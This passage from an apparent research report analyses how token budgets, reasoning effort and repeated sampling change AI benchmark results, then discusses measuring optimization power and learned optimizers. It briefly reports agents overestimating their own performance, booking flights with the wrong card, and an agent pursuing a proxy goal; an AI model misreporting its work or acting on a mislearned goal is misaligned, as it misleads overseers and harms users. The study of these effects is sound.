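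| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench looks small because the budget rose by only 37%. For the same proportional increase in budget, TerminalBench scores may rise nearly as fast as FrontierMath scores, although such a small increase gives only a rough estimate. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. On one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. HealthBench scores barely changed with more than 600 times the usual budget.

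The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is small because most of the benefit comes before the range in the table, not because software engineering needs little computation. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...* reports that success rates on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and published evaluations of SWE-Bench Pro can already use up to 16 million.

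The FrontierMath result is the least certain because it comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is equivalent to 1.4 problems. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training. Gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

### Credit for any correct submission

These curves measure coverage, with the submissions in a run as the candidates, so a run counts as successful if any of its submissions was correct. Suppose the correct answer is 15 and a model without feedback submits 12, then 15, then 18. The run counts as a success from the second submission onward, but a user who took the first or last answer would be wrong.

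A curve of this kind can't fall, because the score stays the same even if further work leads a model to abandon a correct answer. The study therefore can't detect the declines that other researchers found when they forced models to keep reasoning.

In a secondary analysis of the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission, which lowered results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then submitted a worse one. Results on SWE-Bench Pro did not drop, because models that found a working solution kept it. A small pilot suggested that having a language model choose among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks, so part of the gap between coverage and delivered accuracy may be fairly easy to close.

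The gap mostly disappears in the runs with feedback, which stop at the first fully correct submission.

### What feedback adds

Allowing repeated submissions raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, from the first submission to the highest level reached.

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
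| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The effect was larger on Humanity's Last Exam, probably because the model has no tools there and can't test its answers, so the feedback is its only outside information. On TerminalBench, a model can run its own solution and see whether it works.

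Feedback also lets a model find an answer by elimination. The researchers removed multiple-choice questions from the exam for this reason, but elimination also works when the answer is a small whole number. Models took 12 or 13 submissions to reach 90% of their total gain on the exam, compared with three on FrontierMath. Some of the 25 points may therefore come from ruling out wrong answers.

Most runs without feedback ended before using their full budget. On every main benchmark except TerminalBench, at least 92% of these runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, so a higher token limit would have made no difference to them. On TerminalBench, about a third ran out of tokens, which fits its still-rising curve.

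### Newer models reach harder tasks

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts: how many tasks a model can solve in at least two runs, how often it solves those tasks, and how many tokens it needs for them. They estimated each part with a regression that accounts for task difficulty.

From the oldest model to the newest, the share of tasks solved at least twice rose by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 25 on TerminalBench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, 10 on HealthBench and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the increase came mostly from the harder tasks. Newer models were also more consistent on the tasks they could solve, on every benchmark except HealthBench.

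Token savings were less consistent. By the same estimates, the newest model needed about a third fewer output tokens than the oldest to solve a TerminalBench task and a fifth fewer on SWE-Bench Pro, but showed no clear saving on FrontierMath or the exam. Newer models therefore improved mostly by solving more tasks, and less by using fewer tokens on the same tasks. A small fixed budget can hide this improvement. On FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew.

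The Decoder also reports AISI's estimates of the time horizon of frontier models, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the models complete half the time. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about two hours to 14. A twentyfold increase in budget thus allowed tasks seven times as long, which implies that doubling the length of a task takes roughly three times as many tokens. AISI's separate comparison of token use with human working time also shows token use growing faster than task length, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for one hour and billions for one week.

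Progress was not uniform, however. On about 10% to 30% of tasks, newer models did worse than their predecessors.

### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run that could use the whole budget with ten runs that could each use a tenth of it. They counted a task as solved if any submission in any run was correct.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one (tokens) |
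|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.417 | 0.606 | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 0.501 | 0.784 | about 23,000 |
| TerminalBench | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23–30 million |

At the largest budget, ten runs had the better average on every benchmark, though the average difference on FrontierMath was only a third of a problem. This agrees with the equal-budget studies on smaller models. But on the benchmarks with tools, splitting the budget helps only when each run gets hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens. With less, every run stops before it can finish the task.

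Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, and so did Opus 4.6 on TerminalBench. A model that can use a long run well loses more when the run is cut to a tenth of its length, and it needs fewer restarts because its first approach is more often sound.

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is unlikely to come from grading errors. The team rescored a sample with two stronger models and found that the original grader had been strict, accepting only one of 2,186 wrong submissions and rejecting 22 of 184 correct ones. However, the 0.606 figure measures coverage, not delivered accuracy.

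The HealthBench gain is much less certain. The differences between the grader's scores and those of the stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24 there, and an answer needed a score above roughly 0.38 to count as solved. Because this comparison takes the best of ten runs, errors in both directions don't cancel out as McFadyen and colleagues argue; they would in an average. If the errors were independent, the highest score among ten equally good answers would be about 0.37 too high, which is nearly the whole threshold. The real inflation is probably smaller because the errors clustered on particular questions, but it could explain a good part of the rise from 0.501 to 0.784 and some of the HealthBench gain from repeated submissions.

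### Budgets beyond those used in training

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) proposes a distinction that may help explain why newer models keep improving at budgets where older ones level off. A model that learns to reason through reinforcement learning uses some maximum amount of computation per task during training. If that maximum was 100,000 tokens, the model may improve with longer reasoning only up to 100,000 tokens, or it may keep improving at a million, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

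Tillman uses a threshold N such that 99% of all training computation went to tasks that used no more than N each. The maximum used on any one task would be a poor reference point, since a single unusually long training task would raise it without teaching the model much. If performance improves up to 20 times N and then stops, the method has an extrapolation ceiling of 20.

He also measures how fast the improvement continues. Suppose a curve fitted to budgets below N predicts that accuracy will rise from 60% at N to 70% at ten times N, but the model reaches only 65%. It has achieved half the predicted gain, so the slope is 0.5. A slope of 1 would mean the training limit makes no difference.

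Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 were largely confined to their training budgets, and that companies began to get past this limit only within the last year, perhaps only in some domains. This would fit both the fixed trace lengths of many earlier models and the rising curves of newer ones in the AISI study. But the AISI data can't confirm it. The newer models' curves could also rise to 10 million tokens because the companies trained them on much longer tasks, and only the developers know how much computation their models used per task in training.

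Forecasting is easier if returns stop near N, because a developer can then test a model over the whole useful range at budgets already used in training. If the model extrapolates strongly, its best results may come at budgets nobody has tried, so Tillman expects evaluations of dangerous capabilities to become much harder. He also expects better context management and teams of cooperating agents to raise the ceiling.

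### The same model with two kinds of memory

Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much context management can affect performance. In this benchmark, a model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organization behind it, runs models in two harnesses (software that connects a model to its task). In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

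| Harness | Effort setting | GPT-6 Astra's score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Provider Adapter | high | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Provider Adapter | none | 96.7% | not given |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the two main scores, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports the exact costs and the result with reasoning effort set to none. The two runs with reported costs differ in both effort and harness, but effort can't explain the gap in scores, since the run with the lower effort setting scored higher. Even with effort set to none, the Provider Adapter run scored 34 points higher than the Standard run at maximum effort.

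With the Provider Adapter, raising reasoning effort from none to high added only 3.2 points. This doesn't show that reasoning is useless in these games, because a score of 96.7% leaves almost no room for improvement. The adapter also preserves any reasoning the model produces.

On games that the model solved in both harnesses at the same effort setting, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. In the Standard harness, the model probably spent much of its budget redoing reasoning it had not written down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after the company retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction.

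Models need to be compared on the same harness. The Next Web points out that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Astra's own 62.7% is the fairer comparison and still a very large improvement over Sol's score. According to R&D World, the best score when the benchmark launched was 0.50%.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each model's scores at different reasoning levels as a connected line. ARC Prize notes that these lines typically level off as thinking time increases. It cautions that its games are bounded and deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a model that has understood a game can rely on what it learned.

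### A fixed budget on unsolved problems

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom assembled 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026, because benchmarks with known answers can't show what a large budget achieves on unsolved problems. Bloom chose the conjectures for their interest and difficulty from 652 open problems tracked on a website. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in the proof checker Lean.

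Five AI systems were tested with a budget of $300 per problem, so a full evaluation of one model costs at most $20,400. The official rules also limit each model to one attempt per problem and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%.

Epoch AI, the research organization that runs the benchmark, also lists every solution found with or without AI. By late October 2026, the list covered 17 problems, a quarter of the set. So only weeks after Astra's evaluation, at least 15 of the problems it had failed had known solutions.

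These two numbers don't form a return curve. The official score has a known budget and counts every failure. The longer list combines different models, unknown amounts of computation and human work, and nobody has counted the failed attempts behind it. It shows that some of the problems can be solved, but not what budget Astra would need to solve them. Finding that out would require running the same model under the same rules with $3,000 or $30,000 per problem.

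### Higher effort in agents

An agent that books flights or edits files can't always undo a failed attempt, and it may discover a mistake too late to correct it. According to The Decoder, AISI concluded that extra computation generally helps most when agents can check their own work and does little when feedback is missing or delayed.

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They compared a lower and a higher reasoning setting for four models. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark.

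The paper's abstract states that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but this overstates the result because the 21 cases include ties. If effort had no effect, chance would make the higher setting look no better in at least half of the comparisons. Even without ties, a count of 21 or more out of 36 would occur about one time in five. The result is therefore evidence against a large, general benefit from the extra reasoning, but it isn't evidence of harm.

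The extra reasoning was also modest. For the Claude models, the high setting allowed only 4,096 tokens, far below the budgets in the AISI study. All the models date from 2025, and developers have trained later ones much more heavily for agent work.

More reasoning may often have failed to help because agents faced problems that reasoning couldn't fix. In the logs for three of the benchmarks, agents met an obstacle in their environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Agents that took explicit steps to verify their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is only a correlation, and results may be easier to verify on easier tasks, but it fits the view that computation is more useful when it produces new information.

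Accuracy also gives very different failures the same score. A web agent scores zero whether it gives up or leaks a user's credit card details. Kapoor and colleagues found in the logs that agents had booked flights with the wrong card. A system that makes more attempts, or takes more risks at higher effort, could do more harm with the same accuracy.

In most later experiments, higher effort helped agents. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which gives agents five tasks in a row in an interactive environment, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed an average of 3.4 tasks at low effort and all five at high effort. In a harder variant, the share of episodes it completed in full rose from 10% to 90%. Its token use hardly changed, apparently because better reasoning avoided failed searches.

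*CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that use computers, reports that going from low to high effort significantly improved five of ten models and left four unchanged. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. Repetitive reasoning used up its steps, and it reached the 20-step limit in 92% of its failed rounds. Models that reasoned more had lower pass rates than those that reasoned less, even though raising a given model's effort usually helped or had no effect. Comparing natural reasoning traces by length can similarly mislead about the effect of additional reasoning.

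*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) finds that higher effort often solves more tasks overall but fails some that the same agent had solved at lower effort. Randomness alone can produce this. If an agent solves a task 60% of the time at low effort and 70% at high effort, a single run at each setting will show a success at low effort and a failure at high effort 18% of the time, even though higher effort improved the agent's chances. Researchers need several runs per task at each setting to distinguish real losses from chance. In SELF-POT, the agent protocols' failures were too large for chance to be the main cause, and many came from a stage that returned no usable plan.

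Scores that don't rise with effort also need careful interpretation. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got the same score at all five effort settings on each of two software tasks, but the tests couldn't reward any further improvement. On one task, the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. The tasks in *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) left more room for improvement. Across 140 valid runs in which coding agents built statistical models, effort most clearly affected resource use, and its effect on quality depended on the measure. The agents often overestimated their own performance, and higher effort didn't make their estimates more realistic.

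### Trading stocks

Chen and Wang (2026), in *The Price of Thought*, studied a task where the outcome arrives days later and depends heavily on chance. On 241 trading days in 2024, a language model scored 100 large US stocks by their expected returns over the next five sessions. A fixed program bought the ten highest-scoring stocks, bet against the ten lowest, and held each position for five days. Each purchase or sale cost 10 basis points (0.1%). The experiment varied only the reasoning setting for each of three small models, DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

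Each model received three kinds of input: numerical data, news that named the companies, and news with the names removed. This gave nine comparisons between low reasoning and no reasoning (or, for Gemini, the minimum available). Returns after trading costs were higher with low reasoning in six comparisons and lower in three, but all nine 95% intervals for the difference included zero. The largest estimated gain was 6.2 basis points per day (95% interval −7.2 to 19.6), for DeepSeek with numerical data.

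The experiment could only have detected very large effects. Chen and Wang considered a gain of 0.25 basis points per day (about 0.6 percentage points per year) worthwhile. Even the most precise of the nine estimates had a margin of error of 4.3 basis points per day (about 11 percentage points per year). Narrowing that margin to 0.25 basis points would take about 300 times as much data, or some 300 years of trading. The study's more than 800,000 stock predictions don't help much, because all the predictions for one day produce a single portfolio return.

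The change in reasoning was also tiny for GPT-5.6 Luna, which generated only about 370,000 reasoning tokens in the whole study, or roughly 90 for each low-effort task of scoring 25 stocks. Its results therefore provide little evidence about the value of extended reasoning. DeepSeek generated 269 million reasoning tokens, though partly because it also ran at higher settings.

Chen and Wang then repeated the model calls three times on 48 of the dates. With anonymous news, DeepSeek's low setting did worse than no reasoning every time, by an average of 9 basis points per day (95% interval −16.2 to −1.8), which they classify as harm. But the three repetitions used the same market days, so they rule out chance in the model's answers but not in the market. Over the full year, the low setting did slightly better than no reasoning, by 1.4 basis points. If reasoning had no effect and the tests were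 independent, nine such tests would produce at least one result this far from zero about 12% of the time.

More reasoning didn't steadily improve or worsen DeepSeek's returns either. With news that named the companies, maximum reasoning did better than high reasoning on the 48 dates but didn't beat no reasoning. For GPT with anonymous news, the estimated effect of low reasoning was +5.8, −6.7 and −2.4 basis points in the three repetitions. A company that ran the test only once could have adopted or rejected the setting because of random variation.

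Most of these portfolios lost money at either setting, with 13 of the 18 averaging a negative return after costs. The inputs may contain too little information about the next five days for any amount of reasoning to help. A trader also can't submit a portfolio, learn that it was wrong and try again at the same prices, so the repeated submissions that helped on every main AISI benchmark aren't possible here.

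## Search strength measured by outcomes

The experiments so far measured results. Whether a large improvement from extra inference is a sign of strong search depends on how search is defined. Some researchers define it by the procedure a system runs, others by how reliably the system reaches outcomes that would otherwise be unlikely.

### Definitions by procedure and by outcome

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether a system is an optimizer. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search. A person did the searching earlier, by considering different ways to close a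 bottle and choosing this one.

Best-of-n meets the definition because its code visibly generates candidates and compares their scores. A language model writing a single reasoning trace is harder to classify, since it may compare alternatives internally or apply rules of thumb that training selected. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. This and the difficulty of inspecting neural networks make it hard to tell whether a given model is one.

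Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, instead judges a process by its outcomes. He considers it powerful to the extent that it produces results that rank high in its preferences and would rarely come about without it. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, also looks at behaviour but emphasizes robustness. He describes an optimizing system as one that moves from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of target states, even after a disturbance. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate mid-run, the program still ends at 1.414. A bottle cap is not an optimizing system by this definition because it does nothing to bring back a water molecule that has escaped.

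Flint's definition suggests inserting a wrong step into a reasoning trace and checking whether the model still reaches the correct answer. The forced-continuation experiments came close to this, and by Flint's standard the models that kept most of their wrong answers were weak optimizers once they had gone wrong. A vote over many independent samples is more robust, because one bad sample rarely changes the result.

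### Optimization power in bits

To apply Yudkowsky's measure, rank all possible outcomes from best to worst and find the share that are at least as good as the one achieved. Then

optimization power = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

If 4 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, the share is 1/256 and the power is 8 bits. Each further bit halves that share, so a one-in-a-million outcome takes about 20 bits.

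The result depends on the baseline, which is how likely each outcome would be without optimization. The same correct answer to an AIME problem counts as about 10 bits relative to a uniformly random guess among the 1,000 possible answers, 3.3 bits relative to samples from a model that solves the problem 10% of the time, and 0.15 bits relative to samples from a model that solves it 90% of the time. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the choice of baseline explicit by including a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action.

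The result also depends on how the outcomes are ranked. Suppose 10% of a model's proofs are correct, and 1% are both correct and short. A short correct proof scores 3.3 bits if only correctness matters, and 6.6 bits if short correct proofs rank above long ones. If the ranking can be chosen freely, any outcome could look optimized. After 30 coin flips, someone could claim that a mind had wanted exactly that sequence and had exerted 30 bits of power to get it. Yudkowsky answers that assuming a preference is justified only if it shortens the description of what happens. Here it doesn't, because describing the preferred sequence takes 30 bits. Benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because their answer keys are fixed before any model runs.

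A single outcome is weak evidence of a system's power, because a random process sometimes produces a good one. If quality varies continuously, a random draw scores 1/ln 2 (about 1.44) bits on average, and one draw in 1,024 scores at least 10 bits. Estimating a system's power therefore takes repeated trials.

### Search in Go, chess and Hex

Board games are a useful reference case because programmers wrote the search themselves and can vary how much of it a player uses. The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), which is 76% for a 200-point lead.

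*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compares AlphaGo Zero's play with and without search. The program learned Go only by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. When the program played the move with the highest probability, its rating was 3,055. With five seconds of tree search per move, guided by the same network, its rating was 5,185. The difference implies odds of about 200,000 to 1 that the version with search would beat the version without it. These odds don't convert directly into bits per move, because small advantages on each move compound over a long game.

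What such a search achieves depends on its depth (how many moves ahead it looks), its breadth (how many alternatives it considers at each turn) and the quality of its evaluations. Depth and breadth compete for the same budget. If a search considers b moves at every turn and can examine N positions at its deepest level, then

depth = ln N / ln b

An empty Go board has 361 points, so a search of 1,600 positions that considers every move reaches only 1.25 moves ahead. If the search considers only five moves at each turn, it reaches 4.6 moves ahead. Doubling the number of positions adds 0.43 of a move to the narrower search and 0.12 to the wider one. Each extra move of depth multiplies the number of positions needed by the number of moves considered at each turn, which is one reason returns to search tend to be logarithmic.

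AlphaGo Zero's search gives each move a bonus proportional to P/(1 + n), where P is the network's probability for the move and n is the number of times the search has tried it. If one move has a probability of 40% and another 1%, and their estimated values are equal, the search tries the first about 39 times before it tries the second. This narrows the search without permanently excluding unlikely moves. The network also estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop there instead of playing the game to the end.

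Better evaluation can improve play as much as a great deal of search. Silver and colleagues trained several networks on the same games and gave each five seconds per move. Switching to a newer network design added over 600 Elo. Combining move prediction and position evaluation in one network added about 600 more, partly because the combined network computed faster and partly because it estimated the winner better, though it predicted moves slightly less accurately. AlphaGo Zero without any search was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that used search on 176 GPUs.

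In chess, ratings appear to have a ceiling, so the gain from each doubling of search must eventually shrink. *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post on computer chess, postulates that slightly randomized versions of the best programs of the time could score at least 10–15% against any strategy, for example by drawing 20% to 30% of their games and losing the rest. Even perfect play would then be only about 300 to 380 Elo points stronger than these programs. If each doubling of search added a hypothetical constant 60 points, a program would pass this limit after five to seven doublings. The argument depends on the postulate and doesn't show how quickly the gains shrink.

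*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the effect of search in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. An existing program plays perfectly on boards of up to 9×9, so Jones could measure the distance to perfect play. He took networks at various stages of training and varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve when search was plotted on a logarithmic axis. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) points out that the search used in training stayed at 64 positions, so the changes along each curve come entirely from search during play.

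Jones also found that, over the range where strength was still rising, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo, or allowed search to be cut by a factor of about 15 without losing strength. These figures imply that ten times as much search was worth roughly 425 Elo. Search could be reduced this way only until it covered a single position. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar logarithmic returns to training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

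In Hex, a player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games. Jones notes that a very simple model gives the same result: each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. This is best-of-n with a perfect scorer. In this model, ten times the compute adds exactly 400 Elo, slightly less than it added in Hex. Jones treats the resemblance as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games. It is also poor evidence about how the players work, because a player could match the model's results without drawing random numbers.

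### Search during training and search during use

Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, because search during play takes so much less compute. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

Hubinger and colleagues had used the same idea in a simple model of when training should produce a system that searches for itself. Suppose training can apply P bits of optimization, and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a system that can apply x bits of its own in every situation uses up f(x) of the training bits, and training spreads the rest evenly over the N situations. Each situation then receives

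(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Take P = 1,000 and f(x) = 20x. With 10 situations, the total is 100 − x, so any search during use makes the system worse. With 100 situations, it is 10 + 0.8x, so the system should search as much as it can. At x = 50, which uses up all the training bits, it gets 50 bits per situation instead of 10. The model leaves out a great deal, as Hubinger and colleagues say, but it explains why fixed rules are enough for tic-tac-toe while the best chess and Go programs search.

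A network can also learn from the results of earlier search during training. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the moves its own search had chosen, so its rating of 3,055 without search still reflects millions of searches during training.

### Converting a return curve into bits

Language models have no Elo ceiling against which to measure search strength, but their coverage curves provide a natural scale. The conversion below is this report's own arithmetic, not a published result.

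Suppose each sample is correct with a probability of 10%, and a system that draws 100 samples and picks one delivers 27.1% accuracy. With an exact checker, three samples would be enough, because 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. The system therefore does as well as it would with three perfectly chosen samples. Picking out one of m equally likely candidates takes log₂ m bits, so the system has achieved log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits of selection, out of a possible log₂ 100, or 6.6. If p is the accuracy of one sample and A is the delivered accuracy, the equivalent number of perfectly chosen samples is

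m = ln(1 − A) / ln(1 − p)

| Delivered accuracy (p = 10%, 100 samples) | Equivalent perfectly chosen samples | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 27.1% | 3 | 1.6 |
| 65.1% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 99.997% | 100 | 6.6 |

A negative value means that the selector does worse than picking a sample at random.

These bits differ from Yudkowsky's. If all correct answers rank equally, his formula gives each one 3.3 bits here, whether the system drew three samples or a million. The conversion instead measures how much of the sampling budget the selector put to use.

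The formula for m assumes that all problems are equally hard. For a real benchmark, the measured coverage curve can replace it. Brown's fitted curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH reaches 41.4% at about 2.6 samples. One of the selectors in that experiment reached the same accuracy with 10,000 samples, so it achieved 1.4 bits of selection out of a possible 13.3. With 100 samples, it had achieved 1.3 bits out of a possible 6.6. Taking 100 times as many samples therefore added less than a tenth of a bit.

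The scale becomes unreliable when delivered accuracy is near 100%. In the example with p = 10%, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the result from 5.4 bits to 6.0, but a few hundred test problems are too few to distinguish those two accuracies.

### Longer traces without comparison

The formula does not require a system to compare candidates. If a longer reasoning trace raised accuracy from 10% to 27.1%, the formula would also give 1.6 bits, even though the model made only one attempt.

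Extra length can help simply by allowing more steps. For example, a model can track a ball under one of five cups through a long series of swaps by writing down the ball's position after each swap. Each line depends on the one before, and the model never weighs one option against another. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, cite theoretical work showing that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can't solve long enough versions of some problems like this without intermediate text.

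Their own experiments replaced the intermediate text with dots, which kept its length but removed its content. They trained a small model with 34 million parameters on a task called 3SUM, in which the model decides whether any three short digit strings in a list add up to zero in every position, keeping only the last digit of each sum. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 qualifies because the digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 in both positions. On lists of 12 strings, a model that answered immediately was right 66% of the time, which was close to chance, while a model that first produced a row of dots was right every time.

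The dots carry no information for a reader, but the model performs calculations at every position in the text, including the dots. Pfau and colleagues suggest that it could add up one pair of strings at each dot, search in the next layer for a third string that completes the sum, and check at the end whether there was a match at any dot. To test whether the dots mattered, they froze most of a trained model and gave the last layer access to only some of the dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots available and reached 98% with 60% of them.

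Dots add parallel but not serial computation. The model can work on many pairs at once, but it can't write down a result and build on it, so dots wouldn't help it follow the cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. The proposed method for 3SUM also resembles search, because it goes through all the pairs and tests each against a criterion, though none of this appears in the text. The result is therefore better evidence that a model can search without showing it in the text than that longer text helps without search.

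The model also had difficulty learning to use the dots. It needed training examples that wrote out the sum of every pair. When it trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% on slightly longer lists. Examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help either. At the time, commercial models gained nothing from filler text.

Some large models have since begun to benefit from filler. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave open models questions followed by filler (dots, numbers or letters), with a few examples in the same format but no special training. On short chains of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler doesn't help every large model on every task, since Qwen 3 480B gained slightly on a letter puzzle but nothing on addition.

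A typical chain defines one value as 51, the next as twice the first minus 21, and asks for three times the second minus 79. The answer takes a few operations in a fixed order (2 × 51 − 21 = 81, then 3 × 81 − 79 = 164), with no alternatives to compare. Brauer and colleagues could read the intermediate values from the model's internal state at the filler positions. Replacing that state with the one from a similar question changed the model's answer 35% of the time, so the model was using that state. They found that the hidden work looked less like a written derivation than like the model's ordinary calculation spread over more positions. This experiment shows more directly than 3SUM that extra tokens can raise accuracy even when the model doesn't compare candidates.

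### What a curve implies about internal search

A rising curve of performance against inference compute is weak evidence that a model searches internally, because the improvement may come from extra steps or from a program outside the model that draws samples and checks them. In repeated sampling with an exact checker, the system as a whole searches, and coverage can rise steeply even if the model never considers an alternative within any one sample.

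Search can also be present when the curve is flat. Best-of-100 always searches, but if its scores are unrelated to correctness, it is right exactly as often as a single sample. Because it returns the highest-scoring of 100 candidates, it still exerts the full 6.6 bits on its own objective, but it exerts none on correctness. As the Goodhart analysis showed, a flawed score can even make the result worse than a random pick.

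The invented figures below illustrate several other possible causes of a flat curve. In every row, delivered accuracy is the same with 100 samples as with one.

| Cause of the flat curve | One sample | Coverage with 100 samples | One sample from a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 97% | 99% | 95% |
| Strong first guess | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Weak verifier | 40% | 95% | 30% |
| Task out of reach | 2% | 3% | 1% |

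High coverage with low delivered accuracy suggests a problem with the verifier. Distinguishing an easy task from a strong first guess requires a second model as a baseline. If all problems are equally hard, 97% accuracy is worth 0.2 bits in the first row and 3.3 bits in the second when compared with samples from the weaker model. Compared with the strong model's own samples, it is worth zero bits in both rows. A model that has already gained the benefits of search through training may look like a weak searcher on its own return curve, just as an AlphaGo Zero network that already played perfectly would gain nothing from looking ahead.

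### The case for and against measuring outcomes

The main argument for the outcome measure is that it works without access to a system's internals. Researchers can use it to compare a vote, a tree search and a long trace on one scale, even for commercial models whose developers keep their methods secret. The alternative, measuring internal search, also relies on a concept that has no settled definition. *Defining optimization*, a research group's wiki page, describes finding an exact definition as a core research problem. Hubinger and colleagues focus on internal search because they expect it to produce systems that pursue coherent goals, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. In Hex, where the amount of search is known exactly, more search produces better outcomes until play is nearly perfect.

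However, the measure ignores the effort used to reach an outcome. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that it doesn't count the number of trials, and that wealth also lets people achieve unlikely goals. In the example above, a system that needs 100 samples to reach 27.1% gets the same 1.6 bits as one that needs three. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, not the effort of hitting it, and he reserves the word "intelligence" for optimization that is efficient and works across many domains. For inference-time search, reporting the search budget next to the bits easily meets the objection.

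Systems that get the same results for different reasons are harder to deal with. A model that has memorized a benchmark's answers scores as many bits as one that works them out, as long as the questions stay the same. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its results in those mazes would be the same either way. If the doors are blue and other objects are red, an agent that looks for red things will search just as effectively but end up in the wrong place. An outcome measure can detect the difference only if someone tests the agent in mazes like these.
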